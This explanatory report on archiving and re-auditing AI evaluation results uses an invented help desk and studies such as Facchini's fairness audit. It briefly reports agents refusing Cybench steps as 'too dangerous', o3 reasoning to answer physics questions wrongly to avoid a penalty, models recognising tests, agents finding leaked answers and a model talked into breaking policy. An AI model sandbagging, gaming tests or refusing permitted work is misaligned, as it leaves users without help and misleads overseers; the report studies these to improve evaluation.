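$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{\mathcal{L}/N}$$

One evaluation script computes perplexity by averaging the model's error over tokens, while EleutherAI's harness can average it over words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error on the same text gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word.

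The pandas case is the most relevant to archiving. The help desk should save the finished questions and reference answers, each with its own hash, because rerunning the same script with the same seed and source file may no longer produce them.

### When the grader changes

The help desk's grader is also a deployed language model, so its behaviour can drift. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other bodies, advises testers to revalidate the whole grading set-up whenever they change the grading model. Models can respond differently to the same marking scheme. Some give higher marks to longer replies or to replies from models similar to themselves.

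In the help desk's December run, passes fell from 900 to 878, and the new grader passed only 880 of the stored September replies. The company can still call the old grader, so it uses that grader to mark the December replies too.

| Passes (invented) | September grader | December grader |
|---|---|---|
| September replies | 900 | 880 |
| December replies | 897 | 878 |

With the September grader, the December replies lose only 3 passes, well within ordinary variation between runs. The whole change is

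$$878 - 900 = \underbrace{(880-900)}_{\text{grader: }-20} + \underbrace{(897-900)}_{\text{replies: }-3} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{combination}}$$

The last term is small here. It would be large if, for example, the December assistant wrote longer replies and only the new grader rewarded length. The measured change in the assistant would then depend on the grader, and someone would have to read the replies to decide which grader's scores to use.

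This calculation assumes that the September grader is still the same model. The company can check by having it grade the September replies again. If it now passes 899 and changes only seven verdicts, it is probably unchanged, and those seven changes give a rough estimate of its ordinary variation. If dozens of verdicts change, the grader's name may now refer to a different model.

The two graders disagree on 32 of the September replies. The new one fails 26 that the old one passed and passes 6 that the old one failed. Two members of staff should read all 32 without seeing which grader gave which verdict. If they mostly agree with the new grader, the original score was too high. The ledger should then keep the original 900 and show 880 beside it, with the reason for the change.

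Graders that follow a fixed rule can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who kept the agent's submissions can correct such a mistake without rerunning the agent.

### After the old grader is gone

Providers also retire the models used as graders. If the help desk's judge were the snapshot that OpenAI retires in April 2027, the company could use the September column of the table only until then. It should choose a replacement before that date, run both graders on the same stored replies, and save every verdict. It could avoid the deadline by using an open-weight grader and keeping a copy.

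A company that missed the deadline would still have the December column. The new grader passes 880 of the old replies and 878 of the new ones, so by its standard the assistant has hardly changed. The company can use 880 as its new baseline, but it can't compare 878 with the original 900 or find out whether the old grader would have detected a decline that the new one misses.

Human verdicts are useful here because they don't depend on any provider. A random sample of 200 September replies would contain only about 20 failures, so the company should mark all 100 failures and a random 100 of the 900 passes. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of stratified sample, with raters who have not seen the grader's verdicts. Suppose staff overrule 3 of the passes and 10 of the failures. Each sampled pass represents nine, so the corrected total is

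$$900 - 9 \times 3 + 10 = 883$$

This estimate is rough, since 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. But the company can test every future grader on the same 200 replies.

### Transcripts in Inspect logs

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, saves logs in a structured form that other programs can search. The worked example in Dubois and colleagues starts with Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges that agents attempted ten times each. Such logs contain the messages, tool calls and tool results in order, with times, token counts and model names. Some also include the model's reasoning, the scores and the marking scheme.

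The researchers took logs from a larger Inspect archive, removed incomplete runs and used Scout, a companion program to Inspect, to build a database of 1,247 transcripts. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the transcripts and found that some agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They then asked a language model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

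Excluding incomplete runs from the analysis made sense for that question, but the archive should keep them. On Terminal-Bench, the crashed runs were the evidence that the memory limits were wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check τ-Bench Airline, a test that resembles the help desk's. An agent handles a customer's requests and must follow the airline's written policy. A second language model plays the customer, and this model can also change between runs. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents.

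Those averages imply a pass rate of only 1.6% on the removed tasks. The search began with tasks that almost no agent could pass, so removing some of them was bound to raise the average, and the doubling is less impressive than it sounds. The errors are still well supported, because the researchers checked the tasks by hand and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

The researchers could also use the stored transcripts to measure how often a persistent customer talked the agent into breaking the policy, which they could not determine from the original scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A help desk that kept only pass rates could not check for this later.

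Reading the replies can also reveal that a result is false. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested whether judge models could tell a correct answer from a wrong one that another model had written. One judge was right 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The Turkish result appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. Ballı then read the generated answers and found that a five-token limit meant for the judges had also applied to one of the models that wrote the wrong answers, cutting them to a few words. When judging and answer-writing had separate limits, the gap disappeared. Ballı has released a log of about 17,800 model calls, from which anyone can recalculate the published figures without calling a model.

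A transcript may still lack the result of the agent's work. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The archive therefore needs to include the final state of any system the agent could change. For the help desk, a full archive might look like this.

| What to keep | Help desk (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task definitions | 1,000 finished questions and marking notes, with a hash for each and a version number for the set |
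| Scaffold and tool definitions | Program files, tool names and full descriptions |
| Environment | The container itself, its packages, and its memory and time limits |
| Tool responses | Every query and result, plus a working copy of the search index of 28 August |
| Transcripts and final state | Every message and tool call, including failed runs; the assistant changes no records |
| Grader logs | The full text sent to the grader, its model name, its reply and its verdict |

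Task definitions need version numbers because testers will find mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If the help desk corrects a marking note, it should save a new version of the set and mark the old replies again, so that nobody mistakes a higher score caused by the correction for an improvement in the assistant.

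### Frozen tools and live tools

TRACE, the auditing framework that Hagar introduces, keeps the setup around the model fixed. It runs agents in one release of Pi, an open-source scaffold, gives each run an empty workspace, and stops Pi from loading files it finds on the researcher's computer. TRACE logs the complete text before each model call, the request sent to the provider, every tool definition and call, and any change to the workspace files. It also records both the model name requested and the name the provider reports.

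Hagar used fixed sets of articles to test whether a stored sentence about a user changes the sources an agent cites. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, ten times under each of ten conditions, for 3,000 trials in all. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles every time instead of searching the internet, and a second tool opened saved copies of them. When the stored sentence named a publisher that the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. The articles were identical in every condition, so changing search results can't explain the difference. A stored sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

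Frozen responses also have drawbacks. Hagar's tool returned the same articles whatever the agent typed, so terrible search queries would not have lowered a model's score. The articles will become outdated after the vote in November, when a newer model's training data may include the Senate result while the saved pages still describe the race as undecided. Hagar does not claim to reproduce any commercial product.

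The help desk would have trouble with recorded paths. Suppose it replays the September search results to a new assistant, and 360 of the 1,000 queries are worded differently from any on file. Returning an error for those queries would make the new assistant look worse than it is, while returning the nearest recorded result may make a bad query look good. The company can avoid both problems by running the new queries on its copy of the August index, but for a website that someone else owns, saved responses may be the only option.

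Testing with live tools shows what customers get now, including broken pages and slow searches, but the answer key can become outdated. If the refund policy changes from five working days to seven, an assistant that reads the live page will correctly say seven and be marked wrong against the September answer key.

The frozen index is better for deciding whether the assistant has changed, and the live one for deciding whether customers are getting good answers. The company could run the full battery on the frozen index, and 200 recent questions with new marking notes on the live one. If the frozen score holds steady and the live score falls, it can run the old assistant on the same 200 questions. If the old assistant does just as badly, the likely cause is the pages or the questions.

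### Leaked items and models that recognise a test

A battery becomes less informative as people and models see it. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found benchmark datasets on Hugging Face and security agents that found answers in blog posts. A private battery can also leak. The provider of a rented grader receives every question, and a published transcript may end up in the next model's training data. Even without a leak, staff can spoil a battery by rewriting the system prompt until the assistant passes the particular questions it used to fail.

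To detect this, the help desk could draw 1,500 customer questions at random and lock 500 of them away. Suppose that, after a year of prompt changes, the assistant passes 93% of the 1,000 familiar questions and 88% of the locked ones. The standard error of that 5-point gap is about 1.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Questions written a year later would give weaker evidence, because they might be harder.

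A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite another case, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good score would bring a penalty.

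An old environment can also give the model reason to suspect a test, for example if the prompt gives the date as December but every page in the search index dates from August or earlier. Hagar's system prompt set the date of the conversation to match the saved articles, and the help desk can do the same. The help desk can also search transcripts for words such as "test" or "scenario" and compare how often they appear from run to run. That search will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and a model that mentions a test may not have changed its behaviour.

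### Storage and personal data

Text takes little space. The Cybench experiment allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each of 400 attempts, which is at most a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes at four characters a token. Logs can grow much larger if they save the whole conversation before every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation has 100,000 tokens, but such a log has about 5 million. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids the repetition.

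Reading the logs costs more than keeping them. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that its tests generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Kirgis and colleagues accept that having the best models read very long transcripts several times can be too expensive. They argue that this is still cheaper than running more tests, because an agent's model processes the growing text at every step, while a grader processes it only a few times. The help desk could have people read every severe failure, every changed verdict and a small random sample of the rest.

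Personal data is a harder problem, because the archive can preserve what the company is trying to remove. Piotr Nowak had until 21 September to delete the old customer tickets from the support pages, but the copy of the August index still contains some of the customers' names and order numbers. The stored replies include the three leaks he found in testing. Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out personal information when preparing logs, but replacing a customer's name changes the text that the model reads, so an exact replay is no longer possible.

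The company can replace each real name and order number with an invented one, using the same replacement in the index, the questions and the marking notes. It should then run the September assistant on the cleaned copy to get a new baseline. Staff who are still investigating the leaks may need the original for a while, under restricted access. When the company deletes the original, it should record the date in the ledger and list the results that nobody can now repeat exactly.

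## How long does a recorded result stay true?

The help desk's assistant (an invented example) passed 900 of 1,000 items on 1 September 2026. That will always be true, but the company values the score because it hopes the score also describes the assistant its customers use today. The ledger therefore needs a rule for when to stop relying on an old result, based on a fixed date, an event such as a model update, or both.

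### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

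On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. Most of the drop came from formatting, because the June version put display marks around its code and the testing site rejected replies that contained them. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

An earlier version of the study tested only prime numbers and found a larger drop in accuracy, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported as a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the change in the usual guess looked like a collapse in accuracy when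 the test contained only primes. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour on a particular prompt, and saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

The March version of the model may never have been good at identifying primes, even though it scored 84% in the current version of the study. Half of the study's numbers are composite, so a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, though the match may be a coincidence. The same model would call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, because they left out any with a factor below 30.

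The dispute matters less to someone who keeps a ledger than it did to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a company whose software expected bare code would have had a broken product in June, however capable the model was. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

The two versions were separate dated snapshots, so a customer who had chosen the March snapshot by name would have seen none of these changes. The study is good evidence that a result does not carry over from one version to the next, but it did not test whether a fixed version stays the same.

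### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by running the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 model calls in total. Each model read a short pitch for a start-up, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. In the main test, the pitch was always for the same language-learning tool, and only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names were chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Each model assessed each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, so a run took 5,400 calls per model.

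The audit began with four models in September 2025. A year later, Facchini could no longer test three of them by the same route. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that the audit used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was left, so only 10,800 of the 248,400 calls give direct evidence of whether a model under a fixed name behaves the same way a year later.

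The prompts were byte-identical in both years, which rules out a change in the questions. Facchini could show this because the program had saved the finished text of every prompt. The project's files also contained a second version of the prompt, with limits on the amounts, but the saved text proves that no run used it.

The effects are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. Founders from elite universities got €16,950 more on average in 2025 (d = 0.47) and €12,966 more in 2026 (d = 0.37).

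| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
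| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

(The comparison group for names is White American, and for countries it is the United States.)

A joint test of all nine effects gives p = 0.005, so the two September runs probably do differ, but it is much less clear which effects changed. If every call counts as independent, the drop in the elite premium is significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.029). But the calls share only 36 names, and an auditor wants conclusions that also hold for founders with other names. With names as the independent units, the p-value for the elite premium is 0.084 before correction and 0.585 after it, and none of the nine changes is significant after correction. The joint test can still be significant because it combines the evidence from several moderate changes.

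The joint result also calls for a little caution. Facchini chose the hypothesis after collecting both years' data. The test appears to use a standard formula, which tends to make p-values too small when there are as few as 36 groups. It also compares a single run from each year, so a temporary fault on one of the two days could have produced the difference.

In the October run, five weeks after the second audit, the elite premium was 0.38 and no effect had changed detectably. This suggests that the 2026 figures were not a fluke of one day, though nobody can repeat the 2025 run to check its figures. Facchini calculates that the elite premium changed ten times as much in the year as in the five weeks. That ratio is sensitive to small errors because the five-week change was only about 0.01. The estimated effect of a Latinx name moved by 0.09 in those five weeks, about as much as in the whole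 year before.

Other models were less steady. Facchini tested five twice under unchanged names in September and October 2026, and three showed no change that survived correction. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that survived correction with names as the units of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't tell whether Claude changed or its runs always vary that much.

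### A missing model name

In 2025, the audit program did not save the model name returned with each reply, which would have taken a few dozen characters per call. From 2026 it did, and the returned name always matched the requested one. To show which models had answered in 2025, Facchini had to rely on the program's code and the providers' bills. The billed token counts for the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models agreed with the study's records to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so for the one model in the year-long comparison, the code is the only evidence of what answered.

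Even a saved model name would not have explained the change, since Claude's premium moved while its returned name stayed the same. Facchini separates two mechanisms. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example by adding a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. An auditor who sees only the replies can't tell these apart. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Such a change could account for the difference in gpt-4.1, but no document places one between the runs, so the cause is unidentified.

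### Results about one model and results about many

In Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls the model. If the organisation that is responsible for the system also controls it, as the help desk does on its own server, an audit holds until the organisation changes something. If a provider controls the model, the property may persist through every update, but the evidence about one version expires whenever the provider chooses to update it.

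The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the main test, across models from five developers, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. When Facchini tried six different pitches on six models, the premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. The finding that these models favour graduates of elite universities therefore stayed true for 13 months, although the specific figure of 0.47 did not.

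Vague claims stay true longer because they rule out less, but a regulator who limits the size of the gap would still need a new measurement for every model. Similarly, "the assistant sometimes reveals customers' data" will probably stay true longer than the help desk's estimate of 0.3%, but Helen Marsh, who approved the launch, needed the estimate to make her decision.

Replacing a model can also make an old measure misleading. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount between the two groups fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who re-measured only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. The two runs were a year apart, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from the effect of time. Facchini tested old and new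 models on the same day only for OpenAI.

The theory is new. Facchini developed it after the first two audits, and the studies cover only one of its four combinations, the one where a provider controls the model and the property belongs to the class.

### A reversal in two months, and some stability

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change over a shorter time. The study tested how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and graders counted harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. In August 2025, harmful behaviours from the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio.

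This comparison used 14 opening prompts and a model grader. The human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but only by about 2.6 to 1. Still, the reversal is probably real. The ChatGPT-4o endpoint gave roughly the same results in both months, so the prompts, the simulated user and the grader are unlikely to explain the reversal.

However, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias. According to OpenAI's documentation, it points to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, and Kaplan also notes that the provider can redirect it. The study therefore gives good reason to expire a result on an alias whenever the alias moves, but it doesn't show that a fixed snapshot changed. Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so an API test would have described the app poorly even on the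 day it ran.

Other work found that results held up. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%. A 2025 study that Facchini cites tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and got largely consistent answers from an early and a late version. Reversals also get more attention than stable results, so results probably go out of date less often than the well-known cases suggest.

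Reports of stability also need an error bar. Kaplan criticizes earlier drift studies, including ChatLog and the work on ChatGPT-5, for not giving the smallest change they could have detected. Chen and colleagues came closest to giving one. They asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, and the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed.

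### How much warning customers get

Facchini also collected 43 passages from the public documentation and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person sorted them with help from a language model.

| Company | Minimum notice for ordinary models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
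| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the tested models |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

(DeepSeek is not in the table because the audit reached its models through Together AI. The other five rows include that host.)

OpenAI and Mistral both gave less warning than their policies describe. When OpenAI announced the retirement of a batch of old snapshots on 22 April 2026, the first of them had only until 23 July. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. It has kept to six months at other times, including for gpt-5.1 and for some older audio models, whose users have from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A cautious customer would plan for three months' notice.

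People who use the app may get less notice before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change for programmers at that time.

None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period for any particular model, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation, not its commercial terms. Facchini looked only at public documents, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

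A provider can also start serving a different model under an old name. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and, from 8 October, redirected requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but programs that used the old name kept working, so a customer who watched only the replies could easily have missed it.

### After a model is gone

When a provider shuts down a model, the customer can still score its stored replies again but can't send it new prompts. If the help desk discovers a new kind of data leak in 2027, it can't check whether a model retired in 2026 had the same fault. This is less of a problem with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.1, which anyone with suitable servers can still run, though perhaps not in the way that Together AI did.

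According to Facchini, Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. The study lists no such promise from the other five companies. Anthropic could therefore rerun an old model for an investigation or let outside researchers do so. But the promise does not give customers an endpoint, so a company that wants to repeat a test on a retired Claude model would need Anthropic's help.

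An old result also depends on more than the model's weights. Anthropic took its Fable models offline on 12 June 2026. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had the same weights and a new safety filter. To repeat a refusal test from early June, Anthropic would also need the old filter and the rest of the serving configuration, which a promise about weights does not cover.

### By date, by event or all the time

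Facchini explains that since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. Suppose an employer audited a tool built on gemini-3.7-flash on 14 September 2026. The employer could rely on that audit until the following September, even though the model name pointed to a different model 24 days after the audit.

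Here is a rough way to judge whether a year is too long. If an endpoint changes $\lambda$ times a year on average, at random moments, the chance that it has not changed after $t$ years is

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The log-probability tracking described earlier found about one change a year per open-weight endpoint and one every four years per closed endpoint. At those rates, an open-weight endpoint has a 37% chance of staying unchanged for a year and a closed one 78%. Over three months, the chances are 78% and 94%. Many changes would not affect a pass rate, so these figures are more useful for deciding how often to check for changes than for estimating how many results are wrong.

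Facchini wants regulators to require re-audits when a model changes instead of at fixed intervals. This would have caught Google's redirect on the first day. But it would have missed the study's main finding, a difference in gpt-4.1 that Facchini found by repeating the audit a year later, because nobody had announced a change. Re-auditing after changes might be enough if providers had to announce them, which Facchini also proposes. Otherwise, customers also need a set date for repeating the audit.

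Continuous checks can catch unannounced changes, but cheap ones such as hourly endpoint probes often miss new filters and can't show whether a bias has grown. Repeating the audit continuously would take a great many calls. With 5,400 calls in each run, the smallest change in the elite premium that Facchini could reliably detect was 0.10 when calls were the unit of analysis and 0.18 when names were. A company that spread 5,400 calls over a year, at 15 a day, would need many months to notice a fall in the premium from 0.47 to 0.37.

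Checks on the model also won't show that the refund policy has changed or that customers now ask about a new product, so the company still has to test the model on recent questions from time to time.

### A schedule for the help desk

Suppose the copy that the help desk rents for busy days answers 100 customers a week, and an unannounced change lowers its pass rate by 2.5 points. With yearly tests, the change would go unnoticed for 26 weeks on average and cause 65 extra bad replies. With quarterly tests, it would go unnoticed for 6.5 weeks on average and cause 16. A probe that detected the change within two days would keep the number below one.

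These figures assume that the test catches the change, but the 1,000-item battery would miss a drop this small about three times in ten. Quarterly runs still look worthwhile. At $15 each, they cost $45 a year more than one annual run, and they would prevent about 50 bad replies if one such change happens every year.

| When | Own server | Rented copy |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | No test | Endpoint probe; save the model name in every reply |
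| Every Monday | Compare the engine, prompt and index with the record | Read the host's changelog and retirement notices |
| Every three months | Replay the stored set; test 200 recent questions | Full battery; test 200 recent questions |
| Every 1 September | Full battery | Already covered by the quarterly run |
| Announced change, new model name or lasting probe alarm | The check that fits the change | Move traffic to own server; full battery before it returns |
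| Retirement notice | Not applicable | Old and new models on the same day, within a week |
| Score expires | After 12 months, or when the company changes the setup | After 3 months, or at the first trigger |

The score for the company's own copy stays valid longer because only the company can change that copy, and the replay set would reveal a change that somebody forgot to record. The rented copy's score expires after three months even if no probe detects a change.

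The deadline for a retirement is one week because some hosts give only two weeks' notice. Running both models on the same day lets the company compare them without a year of other changes in between. This was possible for only one of Facchini's four pairs. When a redirect comes with three days' notice, a week is too long, so the company would move the overflow traffic first and test afterwards.

An expired score stays in the ledger because engineers still need it as a baseline, but nobody may use it to renew an approval. If nobody has rerun the battery on the rented copy by 1 December, the overflow traffic goes back to the company's own server until someone does. Customers may then wait longer on busy days, so the manager has a reason to have the battery rerun on time.

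## How complete must the record be, and who can check it?

The help desk's schedule (the company and its figures are invented) adds several entries to the ledger every year. If each entry has forty fields, somebody will soon leave a few blank. The company has to decide which fields can be left blank and whether anyone outside the company should be able to check the rest.

### Partial records or a required list

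Contributors to Every Eval Ever, Batzner and colleagues' shared database of test results, can leave most fields blank. By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results, and only about 2,400 of them named the platform that served the model. Requiring that field would have excluded nearly all the results. The researchers estimate that repeating all the tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the model's price. Even the upper figure may be too low, because it assumes answers of about 20 tokens and reasoning models write far more.

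Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, also favour short forms, because developers release models too quickly to fill in long ones. Their card lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with the ability it should measure, the metric and the prompting method. The sample card has no column for temperature, reply length or date, though a developer can add footnotes. Dhar and colleagues also warn against "compliance washing", where a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. Their card does little to prevent this, because it lets developers report whatever tests they chose to run.

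Official guidance recommends more. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated tests from the choice of benchmark to the final report, and its intended readers include companies that deploy models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft in its own guidance of July 2026, and both documents are voluntary. The July guidance still links to the initial draft, so a company that says it follows AI 800-2 should record which version it used.

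Besides full logs and settings, the International Network wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging run or a final one. They should also adjust prompts on one set of items and report the score on another. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. If the help desk kept only 300 of its 1,000 items for the final test, the standard error of a 90% pass rate would rise from 0.95 to 1.7 percentage points. The Network also says the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so the company could tune on 200 and keep 800 for the final test.

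The help desk should require every field and accept "unknown" only with a reason, because it runs its own tests and its harness can write most of the settings to a file automatically. For the rented copy, "GPU driver: unknown, the host does not publish it" is a complete answer, while a blank might mean that nobody looked. Blank fields make sense in a database of other people's results, since nobody can now find out what temperature a tester used three years ago.

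### Five blocks and a random identifier

Every Eval Ever's format has five blocks. The help desk's baseline run would fill them roughly like this.

| Block | What it holds | Help desk, baseline run (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who ran the test, where the record came from, relationship to the model's developer | The company, its own run, third party |
| Model information | Developer, model name, hosted service or local engine | Open-weight model on a local engine |
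| General configuration | Temperature, reply limit and similar settings | 0.2 and 800 tokens |
| Evaluation results | Score, its range, whether higher is better, uncertainty | 90.0%, higher is better, standard error 0.95 points |
| Instance-level data (optional) | Prompts, replies, reference answers, scores, tool calls | 1,000 items in a separate file, with its hash |

Each run gets a UUID, a long random identifier. If records were identified by their settings, such as model, test and temperature, the help desk's three null runs, with 896, 903 and 899 passes, would look like three versions of one result. Two records with the same listed settings may also differ in something nobody listed, such as the engine.

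In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format, a reviewer asked whether runs of one model with different settings should share an identifier. The answer was that every new run gets its own identifier.

Random identifiers make duplicates harder to spot. If two contributors copy the same score from a leaderboard, the database has two records of one run. Its checking software flags likely duplicates but does not reject them, so anyone averaging the scores has to remove the duplicates first.

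### Fields a deployer has to add

Version 0.2.2 of the format has no listed field for residual risk or sign-off, so the help desk could not use it to record that Helen Marsh accepted a leak rate of 0.3%, that Sana Iqbal disagreed, or that the approval expired on 28 September. Among other conditions, the designers included a field only if an existing framework or publication already reported it, and leaderboards don't usually name the person who accepted a risk.

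The format also forbids extra fields at the top level, so the help desk should keep each decision in a separate file that lists the identifiers of the runs it was based on. A separate file would be sensible even if the format allowed extra fields, because an approval may rest on several runs, and one run may support several approvals.

Two other details suit a public database better than a ledger. The format requires the record's creation date but makes the test date optional, and a company needs the test date to detect drift. The format also describes the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer, so the help desk counts as a third party. But the company is testing its own assistant and wants it to pass, and its ledger should state that interest.

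### What the public reports leave out

In *Evaluation Cards* (a separate system from EvalCards), Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much information accompanies published scores. They combined Every Eval Ever's records with data about models and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, which gave them about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked each for a minimal set of fields. For an ordinary test the set has only two, the temperature and the maximum reply length. Tests of agents also need fields such as the plan and limits of the evaluation. If $\mathrm{pop}(f,r)$ is 1 when record $r$ contains field $f$ and 0 when it doesn't, the flag is

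$$G(r) = 1 - \prod_{f} \mathrm{pop}(f,r)$$

A single missing field makes the product zero and raises the flag. The flag was raised for 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of all combinations and the length limit from 95.6%, so at least 93% lacked both.

A two-field requirement is lenient because a report could pass without stating the seed, the hardware or the numerical precision. But some newer models don't accept a custom temperature, so a blank temperature field may be correct for them.

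The comparison between developers and third parties rests on the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had published results, under 0.4% of all the pairs in the study. On average, developers' records had 0.0% of the minimal fields and third parties' had 16.6%. How a result enters the database may also matter. A converter copies the temperature automatically when a tester contributes logs from a common harness, but if a score comes from a leaderboard, a temperature that the developer gave in a technical report may never reach the record. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting itself. Testing that would require comparing a sample of records with the developers' original reports.

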